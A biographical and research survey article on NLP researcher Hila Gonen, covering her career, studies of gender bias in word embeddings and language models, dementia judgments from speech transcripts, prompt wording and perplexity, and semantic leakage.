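# Hila Gonen: career and research on bias, prompting and multilingual language models

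## Career, collaborators and public statements

Hila Gonen is a computer scientist who works in natural language processing (NLP), the study and development of computer systems that handle human language. She mainly studies language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next and can then write text. In much of her research, she looks for flaws in these models, such as tying professions to one gender or serving speakers of some languages worse than others. She has been an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia (UBC) since August 2025, according to her home page, *Hila Gonen*. In 2026 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) appointed her a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post within Canada's national AI strategy. CIFAR's *Hila Gonen* lists her institutions as UBC and Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute.

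### Education and posts

Gonen took her bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. According to a November 2025 profile by UBC Computer Science, she chose the subject because it would be useful in many fields, and became interested in NLP at a seminar in her third year. Her master's, however, was in the theory of computer science. Orna Kupferman supervised it, according to Gonen's speaker biography for the data-science conference WiDS TLV (2019).

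Gonen returned to language for her doctorate at Bar-Ilan University. The Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence (IAAI), in *Prizes of IAAI*, lists Yoav Goldberg as her adviser and *Multilinguality and Bias in Language Modeling* as her thesis. Goldberg is a professor at Bar-Ilan and, according to the home page *Yoav Goldberg*, research director of the Israeli branch of the Allen Institute for AI. The year of Gonen's degree is unclear. She was still a doctoral student when she spoke at WiDS TLV in 2019, she received a Rothschild postdoctoral fellowship in 2021, and her thesis was runner-up for the IAAI's 2022 award, which would all fit a finish in 2020 or 2021.

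Gonen's papers from those years cover both subjects in the thesis title, bias and multilingual work. The work on bias began with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, one per word, that a program learns from text so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg argued that the existing methods for removing gender bias from embeddings mostly hid it. The multilingual work goes back further, to a 2016 paper in which the two used translations to help a program work out which sense a preposition has in a sentence.

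Gonen then worked at Amazon. In an undated self-introduction for People of NLProc's *Hila Gonen*, she calls herself a research scientist at the company, while her home page and several later biographies describe the job as a postdoc. The two labels may well refer to the same position. Two papers on product reviews, from 2021 and 2022, probably come from her time there. The earlier one is about finding a single helpful sentence to represent a product's reviews, which would be useful in voice shopping, for example.

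The biographies also differ on what followed. UT Austin's *Hila Gonen*, written for an award in 2022, and Underline's speaker page, *Hila Gonen*, both list her as a postdoctoral researcher at Meta AI and the University of Washington at the same time. Schmidt Sciences' *Hila Gonen* puts Meta AI before Washington. She was certainly at Washington by April 2022, because *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) lists it as her only affiliation. Most likely, the two posts overlapped and the one at Meta ended first. The Schmidt biography mentions the award for which UT Austin's was written, so it must be the later one, and by then she may have held only the Washington post. She accepted UBC's offer in December 2024 and moved there in August 2025.

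### Collaborators, workshops and awards

Her co-authors fall into two groups, one on each side of the Atlantic. The ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, lists eleven publications with Goldberg in *Hila Gonen*, more than with anyone else. Two of these papers are counted twice because they appeared at both a workshop and a larger conference, which leaves nine separate works from 2016 to 2022. Other students of Goldberg's, notably Shauli Ravfogel and Yanai Elazar, worked on some of them. Ravfogel and Elazar worked with Gonen and Goldberg on a method for deleting information such as gender from a model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes internally for a word or passage. The method relies on classifiers, programs that learn to sort inputs into categories.

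Gonen's second group of collaborators formed at Washington. The Anthology lists nine publications each with Terra Blevins and Luke Zettlemoyer, seven with Noah Smith, and five each with Orevaoghene Ahia and Yulia Tsvetkov. None of the five co-authored a paper with her before 2022. Smith's research group, Noah's ARK, also listed Gonen as a postdoc. Its other members included Ahia, then a doctoral student, and Elazar, who had also moved from Bar-Ilan to Washington.

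With this group, she worked on a wider range of subjects. Several papers deal with prompts, the text a user gives a language model to get an answer. Others deal with tokens, the words or parts of words that a model splits text into. Ahia led a 2023 study of how tokens affect the price users pay in different languages. Companies charge by the token, and the same content takes many more tokens in some languages than in others.

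Gonen has also been first author less often since 2021. In NLP the first author has usually done most of the work on a paper. She is first author on seven of the eleven distinct papers that the Anthology lists up to 2021, and on three of the twenty since: the 2022 paper on gender in multilingual models, a 2023 paper on why some prompts work better than others, and a 2025 paper on semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in a prompt shifts the model's answer towards that word's meaning. On most of the other papers since 2021 she was one contributor among several, often with a doctoral student in the lead.

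She also co-edited the proceedings of the Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing in 2021 and 2022, and of the Workshop on Multilingual Representation Learning in 2022 and 2025, a job that workshop organisers normally do. She gave a keynote at the multilingual workshop in November 2024.

Two of her papers have won best-paper awards, one at the CoNLL conference in 2019 and the other at the RepL4NLP workshop in 2022, according to Amii's *Hila Gonen*. The Anthology lists only one of her papers at each venue. The CoNLL paper shows that grammatical gender distorts the embeddings of nouns for inanimate things, and the RepL4NLP paper is the multilingual gender paper. Both combine her two doctoral themes. Her personal awards are mostly for the postdoctoral stage. Besides the Rothschild fellowship, they include a Fulbright, a Schmidt award for Israeli women in computer science, selection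 as a 2022 EECS Rising Star, and a career-development award from the Weizmann Institute in 2023. Amii also lists a Google Academic Research Award, without a year.

### Research aims and public remarks

On her home page, Gonen divides her research into three areas. The first is the control and interpretation of models, which means understanding why a model behaves as it does and steering what it generates. The second is reliability, safety and fairness, which involves making models more consistent and reducing biases and risks. The third is multilinguality, where she wants tools that serve speakers of as many languages as possible and also wants to understand how a model comes to connect languages.

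Her research areas overlap. OmniGuard, a 2025 system she co-authored, draws on all of them by using a model's internal representations to detect harmful prompts across languages.

Her fullest public remarks are in the UBC profile. She says that gender bias persists in today's models, and that she wants her new group to work towards models that give the same answer when a question is rephrased and decline to answer when they lack the facts. She advises students to look for "failure modes", the cases in which a system breaks down, and to "make sure that things actually work in practice". Her own work tends to follow this advice. *Lipstick on a Pig*, for example, tested whether methods with convincing results had really removed the bias.

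In October 2024 she moderated a panel on safety in AI at the annual research showcase of Washington's Allen School of computer science. This role suggests an interest in the subject more than a position on it. In the UBC profile, she describes dangers that chatbot users already face, such as biased advice and invented events. She does not discuss regulation or the larger risks that some researchers expect from more capable systems, either in the profile or on her home page.

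### Judging dementia from language

Health is her newest interest. She told UBC that she hopes to work with medical researchers on tools that save clinicians time and help with early diagnosis, and she had already contributed to one related study. *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues, 2025) compares the cues that people without medical training and language models use to judge from someone's words whether that person has dementia. Both kinds of judgment are realistic, since relatives often spot the first signs before any doctor does and older people now talk to chatbots regularly. Researchers at the Technion, an Israeli university, led the project, and Gonen was the fourth of five authors. The paper appeared in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences.

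The study used 514 transcripts from a standard clinical exercise in which people describe a drawing of a domestic scene with a boy stealing cookies. Of these, 283 came from people with a diagnosis. The team counted every diagnosis as "dementia", including mild cognitive impairment, the stage before daily life is affected. Twenty-seven lay people, mostly young adults, read transcripts and labeled each "healthy" or "dementia" by intuition. Ten of them judged each transcript, and the majority vote determined the label. Three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did the same task, again by majority vote.

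To find out which cues drove the verdicts, the team worked with a neurologist and a neuropsychologist to write 38 yes-or-no questions about a description. Does the speaker mention the boy? Is the vocabulary rich? Does the speaker sound irritable? GPT-4o answered all 38 for every transcript, 19,532 answers in total, after a check against three human annotators on a small sample. The team then fitted a logistic regression, which assigns each cue a weight:

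$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the verdict "dementia", and each $x$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not. The procedure drops cues that add little. A positive weight raises the odds of "dementia". For the language models' verdicts, disfluency (stumbles and broken-off phrases) had a weight of 2.16, which multiplies the odds by $e^{2.16}$, or almost nine. Rich vocabulary had a weight of −1.46, which cuts the odds by about three quarters. The team fitted the same kind of equation to the lay verdicts and to the real diagnoses.

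The equation explained the lay people's verdicts poorly. Its fit was only 0.058 for them, compared with 0.209 for the diagnoses and 0.527 for the models, on a scale where 0 means that the cues explain nothing and 0.2 to 0.4 already counts as strong. This was partly because the lay people often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.28, compared with 0.465 among the models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

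Only four cues were reliably linked to the lay readers' verdicts: vague language, short sentences, mention of the girl, and mention of the mother. The readers misread one of them, taking short sentences as a sign of health when they were associated with a diagnosis of dementia. The models used many more cues, including expressions of emotion and talk about what the people in the picture were thinking.

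All this extra information bought the models surprisingly little. They caught 60% of the diagnosed cases and the lay majority caught 57%. Both erred mainly by missing dementia: such misses made up 70% of the models' errors and 65% of the lay people's. (A figure caption in the paper puts the cases missed by either group or both at 98, which cannot be right if the percentages are, since the lay people alone would have missed about 122.)

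Peled-Cohen and colleagues then looked at the 121 transcripts on which the lay majority disagreed with both the models and the diagnosis. Here vague language pushed lay judgments towards "healthy", the reverse of its usual effect, and they conclude that people use the cue inconsistently. This seems to me the weakest step in the paper.

It selects transcripts where the lay verdict contradicts both the models and the diagnoses, so any cue that those two link to dementia will tend to appear reversed for the lay readers, whatever their actual reasoning. The lay readers' low agreement with one another is better evidence of inconsistency.

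The pattern is clearer in the 88 transcripts where the models were alone in their verdict. When these transcripts had no signs such as hesitation, repetition, grammatical slips or disfluency, the models' majority verdict was always "healthy". This is consistent with the heavy weight on disfluency in the full set.

Afterwards, 18 of the lay readers described what had guided them. They most often named repeated ideas, disfluency and improbable readings of the picture, none of which was reliably linked to their verdicts. Some also named the four cues that were. The artificial setting probably made their judgments worse. They were not native speakers of English, had no voice or face to go on, and read only a single text by a stranger. They therefore lacked the baseline that a daughter has when she notices that her father has begun to talk differently.

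A follow-up, *Human and LLM judgments of cognitive impairment from language* (Zadok, Peled-Cohen and colleagues, 2026), appeared in a medical journal, *Alzheimer's & Dementia: Diagnosis, Assessment & Disease Monitoring*, with the two lead authors in reverse order and Gonen again fourth. It uses the same design and reports the same main findings. The paper raises the possibility of using language models as screening tools, but stresses that the models treat fluency as a sign of cognitive health. That is a serious defect for screening, because people in the early stages of decline, whom a screening tool most needs to detect, may still speak fluently.

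## Gender bias in word embeddings: hiding it and removing it

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that word embeddings pick up gender stereotypes. When they used a popular set of embeddings to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x", the result was "homemaker". They also proposed a way to measure the problem. An embedding is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a gender direction, and a word's bias is its projection on that direction, meaning how far it points that way:

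$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$$

A positive number means that the word leans male, a negative one that it leans female.

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg tested two debiasing methods that rely on this measure. Bolukbasi's own method edits embeddings after they are trained. It leaves alone words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and subtracts the part along the gender direction from every other word's vector, so that the projection is zero. It also makes these neutral words equally close to both words in pairs like "mother" and "father".

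Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2018) changed the training instead. Their procedure pushes most of the gender information into the last number of each vector by making known male and female words differ there. It also keeps the rest of each neutral word's vector at right angles to the gender direction. Anyone who wants neutral embeddings can then drop the last number.

### Why a zero projection is not enough

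An invented example with three dimensions shows what can go wrong. Let the first number stand for gender, with male as positive:

- nurse = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
- receptionist = (−0.8, 0.6, 0)
- captain = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, 0.8, 0), (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8), so all three projections are zero. But nurse and receptionist now point in the same direction, and captain is at right angles to both. The cosine of the angle between nurse and receptionist, the usual measure of similarity, has risen from 0.96 to 1. Anyone who knows that "receptionist" used to lean female can guess that "nurse" did too, because the second number was also correlated with gender.

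Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern in real embeddings. They compared each debiased set with an ordinary one after removing words that are gendered by definition.

| Test | Bolukbasi, before | Bolukbasi, after | Zhao, before | Zhao, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Original bias vs. bias by neighbours (correlation) | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
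| The same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The clustering test used a standard algorithm to sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups by position alone. Random sorting would be about 50% accurate. The neighbour test counts how many of the words closest to a given word originally leaned male. "Nurse", for instance, stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The last test trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others.

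They also tested whether male and female first names were still associated with stereotyped words in three comparisons: career versus family, mathematics versus arts, and science versus arts. All three associations remained statistically significant under both methods. The weakest result was for science versus arts under Bolukbasi's method, with a p-value of 0.0467, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

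Some of the associations that survive surely reflect ordinary meaning, since "nurse" and "caregiver" would be neighbours even in a society without stereotypes. This matters less than it might seem, because a program can exploit an association whatever its origin. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé classifier that never sees an applicant's gender. If it learns from past decisions that favoured men, it can mark down words typical of women's résumés, and then similar words it has not met before. They consider this a more likely route to discrimination than analogies about homemakers, which they call "party tricks".

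They did not build such a classifier, so they showed that bias remained but only argued that it could do harm. They tested only two debiasing methods, on English words and two genders. The embeddings were also static, meaning each word has one vector whatever sentence it appears in, whereas today's language models compute a new vector for every context. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already mentioned the leftover bias, as "indirect bias", in a longer version of their paper, but they had not measured how much of it remained or offered a remedy. Gonen later told UBC Computer Science that the work was valuable because it made people realise "that it's a real challenge to remove these biases".

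### Changing the training text

Gonen and Goldberg thought training was the right stage to remove bias. The same year, Gonen worked on two papers that start even earlier, with the text used to train embeddings.

Gonen led *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019). In Italian, "viaggio" (journey) is masculine and "gita" (trip) is feminine, so the articles and adjectives around them take different endings. A word's embedding depends on the words around it, which pushes these two nouns apart despite their similar meaning. The effect is large enough that the Italian word for soup has a projection of −0.079 on the gender direction, close to the −0.10 of "nurse" in English.

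To measure the effect, Gonen and colleagues compared pairs of inanimate nouns. Italian pairs with the same gender had an average similarity of 0.442, and pairs with different genders had 0.385, a gap of 0.057. For the English translations of the same pairs, the gap was 0.009. Bolukbasi's method brought every noun's projection to zero but narrowed the gap only to 0.049, a sixth of the way to the English level.

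Next, they trained new embeddings on text in which they had changed the words around the nouns but not the nouns themselves. For Italian they put the surrounding words into the feminine, and for German they replaced them with their dictionary forms. This closed 91.67% of the excess gap in Italian and all of it in German. The conversion needed care, because a simpler version for Italian, which put everything into the masculine, closed only 35.42%. One difficulty was "delle", a feminine form of "of the", which has two masculine counterparts, the common "dei" and the rarer "degli". A program that always picks "degli" surrounds feminine nouns with a rare word, which again marks them as feminine.

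Grammatical gender is easier to target than gender stereotypes because a dictionary lists the endings that mark it. English articles and adjectives, for example, don't change form next to "nurse" to mark the stereotype that nurses are women.

In *It's All in the Name* (2019), Rowan Hall Maudslay of Cambridge, Gonen and two colleagues tried to remove stereotypes from English text. Hall Maudslay led the project and Gonen was the second author. They started from an existing method that copies the training text, swaps words like "man" and "woman" in the copy, and trains on both versions. The more refined form of that method skips pronouns that refer to a named person, so that Elizabeth doesn't become a "he". But a passage about Tom, in which "he" is a powerful executive, then appears twice unchanged, which strengthens the link between "he" and "executive".

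Their solution was to swap the names as well. Using US birth records, they paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones that were about as common and about as strongly tied to one gender. They also made the swaps in each document with a probability of one half, instead of adding a swapped copy of the text.

This method worked better than any other in the comparison against the kind of leftover bias that Gonen and Goldberg had measured. The 1,000 most biased words separated less neatly into male and female clusters, and the cluster purity score dropped by 58% on news text and 39% on Wikipedia, an average of 49%. Adding the same names to Bolukbasi's method reduced the score by only 11% and 1%, so the longer word list does not explain the success. Bolukbasi's method generally did slightly better, though, on direct links between gendered words and stereotyped ones.

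Even so, a classifier could recover the original leaning of 88.9% of biased words on Wikipedia. Gonen and Goldberg had found a similar figure after Bolukbasi's method, though on different embeddings. Hall Maudslay and colleagues doubt that the classifier should ideally do no better than chance, since "engineer" and "car" may be close for reasons largely unrelated to gender. They also found that Bolukbasi's method removes too much. On news text, its best version got 27.1% of legitimate analogies (such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece") wrong, compared with 9.3% for untreated embeddings.

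### Deleting gender by repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, went back to editing finished vectors, but let a program find the directions to delete. Gonen was the third of five authors. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, which separates categories with a flat boundary, to predict gender from the vectors. With two categories, such a classifier amounts to a single direction $w$.
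2. Delete that direction from every vector $x$. If $w$ has length 1, the new vector is $x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w$. The classifier now computes zero for every word and is useless. (The vectors for which it computes zero are its nullspace, hence the name.)
3. Train a fresh classifier on the new vectors. It has to find another direction, since the old one is gone. Delete that one too.
4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common category.

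The invented words show why repetition helps. After the first number is gone, a new classifier can still separate them by subtracting the third number from the second, which gives 0.8 for nurse, 0.6 for receptionist and −0.8 for captain. Deleting this direction turns the three words into (0, 0.4, 0.4), (0, 0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.4, 0.4). This removes the stereotype, but also every difference between nurse and captain. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so deleting a direction removes less of their other information.

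Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on embeddings of the 150,000 most common words. A linear classifier's accuracy in separating male-leaning and female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is chance level. The gendered clusters disappeared, and the links between first names and stereotyped words were no longer significant. Removing ten learned directions lowered the classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for ten directions taken from obvious pairs like "woman" and "man".

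However, the method protects only against linear classifiers. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Much of the bias also remained by a test from *Lipstick on a Pig*, in which the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

The evidence on nonlinear classifiers is partly contradictory. Ravfogel and colleagues report that the type of classifier used in *Lipstick on a Pig* did no better than chance after INLP. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (*Shielded Representations*, 2023) trained the same type after INLP and got 94.42% accuracy. The teams also disagree about the name tests, where Iskander and colleagues still found significant links, so they probably used different settings. Iskander and colleagues' own method, which deletes what a neural network has learned instead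 of what a linear classifier has, lowered the accuracy to 69.89%, still well above chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested INLP on predicting people's occupations from short online biographies, using 393,423 biographies and 28 occupations. They measured unfairness by comparing how often the classifier correctly identified men's and women's occupations, then combining the gaps across occupations. With representations from BERT, an early language model, INLP cut the combined gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With simple word counts, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%. INLP also reduced bias more than deleting names and pronouns did. In a comparable set-up, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was 0.71 after deleting names and pronouns, compared with 0.425 after INLP.

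Later work suggests that most of INLP's rounds are unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) averaged the vectors of the male words and those of the female words, then deleted the direction between the two averages. This single step reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds. The neural network recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy, slightly less than after INLP, and the neighbour test gave about the same result. The single step also changed the rest of the space less, replacing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, compared with 43 for INLP.

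INLP also brought the embeddings closer to human judgments of which words are similar, which had seemed to be an extra benefit. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got nearly the same gain by deleting random directions after their single step, so the gain came from having fewer dimensions and had nothing to do with gender. Researchers who use INLP to find out what a model does with some piece of information may therefore be measuring INLP's side effects. Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg found in 2022 that removal also doesn't carry over well from one language to another.

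### Gender bias in current models

In her 2025 interview with UBC, Gonen gave salary advice as an example of bias that persists. If someone asks a language model what salary a friend should expect, the answer tends to be lower when the friend has a traditionally female name.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, October 2026) supports her. Born and colleagues sent four models 80,000 queries about equally qualified job candidates, changing only first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, by $5,820 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. The models also gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women and to stock options for men, although the prompts didn't mention family. The study used only stereotypically White names and American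 jobs, and it did not examine whether people follow the advice.

Gender bias in language models can come from descriptions of a person as well as from names. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The work history was identical, but the versions differed in names, pronouns and descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher. A smaller experiment on four models tested these cues separately. The stereotyped descriptions made a detectable difference in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Gonen and Goldberg described a similar danger in 2019, that words with no explicit gender can still carry gender associations.

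The bias sometimes favours women. The models tested in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mostly rated women as more qualified and more hireable, yet suggested higher pay for men. The measured bias also depends on the test. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) found almost no differences when they gave models a male or female identity and had them answer exam questions, but pronounced bias when they asked the models for salary advice.

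Attempts to debias current models run into a similar difficulty. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied prompts that tell a model to ignore race and gender when choosing whom to interview. These prompts work in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the models favoured women and Black candidates, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, and their written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

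Other methods change the model itself, with mixed results. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that when four debiasing methods were tested on ten models, reducing one bias, such as gender bias, often worsened another, such as religious or racial bias. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that makes a model unlearn stereotypes without reversing them. The same fix worked on several variants of a model, which the method's developers take as evidence that bias forms in the first stage of training and persists through later adjustments.

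Karvonen and Marks got the most encouraging result, using a method related to projection. They computed the average difference between a model's internal vectors for two groups, much as Haghighatkhah and colleagues had done with words, and then moved every vector to the midpoint along the direction of that difference. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%, with little damage to the models' general abilities. This is a harder test than the one Bolukbasi's method passed in 2016, because Karvonen and Marks found their directions in one set of texts and measured actual decisions on another. But the test covers only whom to interview, and the salary studies show that a model's treatment of men and women can vary from one question to the next.

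## How the wording of a prompt changes the answer

A language model's answer can change with the wording of a question even when the meaning stays the same. In AG News, a standard task, the model sorts news stories by topic. OPT 175B, a 2022 model from Meta, sorted 40.9% of the stories correctly when the prompt was "What is this piece of news regarding?" Its accuracy was 52.4% with "What is this article about?", 68.2% with "What is the best way to describe this article?", and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

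In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), Gonen, Iyer and colleagues tried to explain why some wordings work better than others. Gonen led the project, and Luke Zettlemoyer was the last author. They hypothesized that a model does better with familiar wording because similar phrases appeared often in its training text. Counting those phrases was not a workable test, since only 9 of their 108 prompts for AG News appeared in the training text word for word, and many companies keep their training text private. The team instead used perplexity as an indirect measure of familiarity.

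### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how unexpected the actual tokens of a text were to the model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to token $t_i$, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.5, each logarithm is −0.693, and the perplexity is $e^{0.693}$, or 2. If every token has a probability of 0.125, the perplexity is 8, which is equivalent to choosing from eight equally likely tokens each time.

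Gonen and colleagues computed the perplexity of each prompt together with an input, such as a news story, and averaged it over 1,000 inputs. They left out the correct answers, or labels, which people usually have to supply by hand, so ranking prompts by perplexity requires no labels.

### Testing the hypothesis

The team used seven classification tasks and two word tasks, finding antonyms and translating single words. They wrote 4 to 13 prompts for each task, had GPT-3 paraphrase them, then translated the results into languages such as Danish and Italian and back into English. For AG News, 4 prompts became 23 after paraphrasing and 108 after translation. The other tasks ended up with 94 to 178 prompts each. The team tested the prompts on three sizes of OPT and on Bloom, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters.

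They also used the hypothesis to develop a method for choosing prompts, called SPELL (Selecting Prompts by Estimating LM Likelihood). The user writes a few prompts, expands them as above and keeps those with the lowest perplexity, for example the lowest three. The table gives the correlation between perplexity and accuracy, where a negative number supports the hypothesis. It also shows how many accuracy points SPELL gained over the average handwritten prompt.

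| Task | Correlation, OPT 175B | Correlation, Bloom | SPELL gain, OPT 175B | SPELL gain, Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | −0.77 | −0.44 | +6.5 | −12.5 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.20 | −0.59 | +10.2 | +10.0 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | −0.51 | −0.35 | −5.7 | +1.0 |
| Emotion | −0.30 | −0.48 | −1.1 | +3.6 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | −0.04 | −0.25 | +3.1 | +3.6 |
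| Tweet Offensive | +0.18 | −0.20 | −2.3 | +7.8 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | +0.14 | −0.08 | +1.4 | +2.5 |

Most of the correlations are negative, but the one for film reviews on OPT is +0.14, which could be chance. But when the team used the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, the correlation was +0.35 and statistically significant. OPT already sorted 86% of the reviews correctly on average, which left less for a better prompt to improve.

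Word translation gave the most consistent results, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.48 for all nine languages on OPT. Some of the correlation was due to punctuation. Prompts that put the words in quotation marks had both lower perplexity and better results, and among those prompts alone the correlation was only −0.28 to −0.38. Perplexity often reflects such details. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". In its two grammar tests, the differing words explained at most half of the change in perplexity.

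SPELL's average gain was 1.8 points on OPT and 2.3 on Bloom, but only about 0.3 and 1.0 without Newspop. It lost to the handwritten prompts on AG News with Bloom, where the low-perplexity prompts scored 51.0%, hardly better than the average of all 108, while the four handwritten ones averaged 63.5%. Familiar wording helps, but other things evidently matter too. On a typical task, OPT and Bloom shared about seven of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts, but only about three of their ten most accurate ones.

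### What else good prompts have in common

Gonen contributed to two other papers from the same period that help to fill this gap. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) searched for prompts automatically. Earlier search programs found prompts that worked well but were gibberish. Shi and colleagues added a penalty for high perplexity, which kept the prompts readable, and random noise, which made them more varied. One prompt they found for judging film reviews was the fragment *Kubrick, "The Shining*. Adding it before each review raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 66.5% to 87.5%, about the same as with the best gibberish prompts.

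The successful prompts tended to be related to the subject of the task and to balance the model's preferences between the possible answers. For example, if a model favours "positive" before it has read a review, a prompt like "disappointing" can help. Searching for prompts with these two properties, without using any labels, beat an existing label-free method by about 5 points on average over three tasks (the paper's figure of 7.0% is the relative gain). *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports partly similar findings. Its analysis of 132,000 prompt variants links consistent results to specialist terms, but also to explicit instructions, which Shi and colleagues' prompts lacked. They suspected that their prompts lacked instructions because GPT-2 had not been trained to follow them.

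Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, used prompts to test how much grammar a model has learned. Their method, structured prompting, gives the model a few example sentences with every word labelled, such as "noun" or "verb". The model then labels a new sentence one word at a time, and each word and its label become part of the prompt for the next. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX labelled words more accurately than a program that gives each word its most common label, but it did slightly worse than that program at dividing sentences into phrases.

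Blevins and colleagues changed the labels to test whether the model was just repeating labelled text from its training data. Replacing them with arbitrary numbers cut the score for labelling parts of speech by 25.8%, so the model could still apply much of its knowledge. Shuffling the real labels, so that "noun" might mean verb, cut it by 50.5%. In 61.4% of the resulting errors, the model used the label's normal meaning and ignored the examples. Familiar words can therefore also hurt performance when a prompt gives them new meanings.

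### Are newer models still sensitive to wording?

OPT and Bloom are old models, and their sensitivity to wording may partly reflect how researchers scored them. The models rarely wrote the exact label, so Gonen and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this kind of scoring exaggerates sensitivity to wording. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompts. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

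So individual answers can change even when average scores are stable. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers from two models, and all 12 prompts led to the same verdict on only 73% of the questions. This matters to someone who asks a single question, because they depend on that answer rather than on the average over a whole test.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that two commercial models from 2025 were still sensitive to wording. They asked the models to write the letter of the right answer, so scoring by probability can't explain the result. On six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging type of rewording lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 5.7 points, but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4. Typos and similar errors lowered the scores by up to 9.3 and 6.5 points respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look worse, but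 GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and these may be easier for a model than the way real users write.

Training can reduce the problem but not remove it. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on several wordings of each task. After training, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40% to 57% of performance. Using only one wording in each batch of training examples mostly worked as well as more elaborate procedures. When they mixed wordings in a batch, the different versions often pushed the model's parameters in opposite directions. But their main score measures how much an answer overlaps with the expected text, so Hua and colleagues' objection may apply to these results too.

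### Semantic leakage

Words in a prompt that have nothing to do with the question can also affect the answer. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues call this semantic leakage. Gonen led the first study of it in text generation, *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, which appeared online in 2024 and at the NLP conference NAACL in 2025. In one example, GPT-4o completed the prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves", which koalas eat but people don't.

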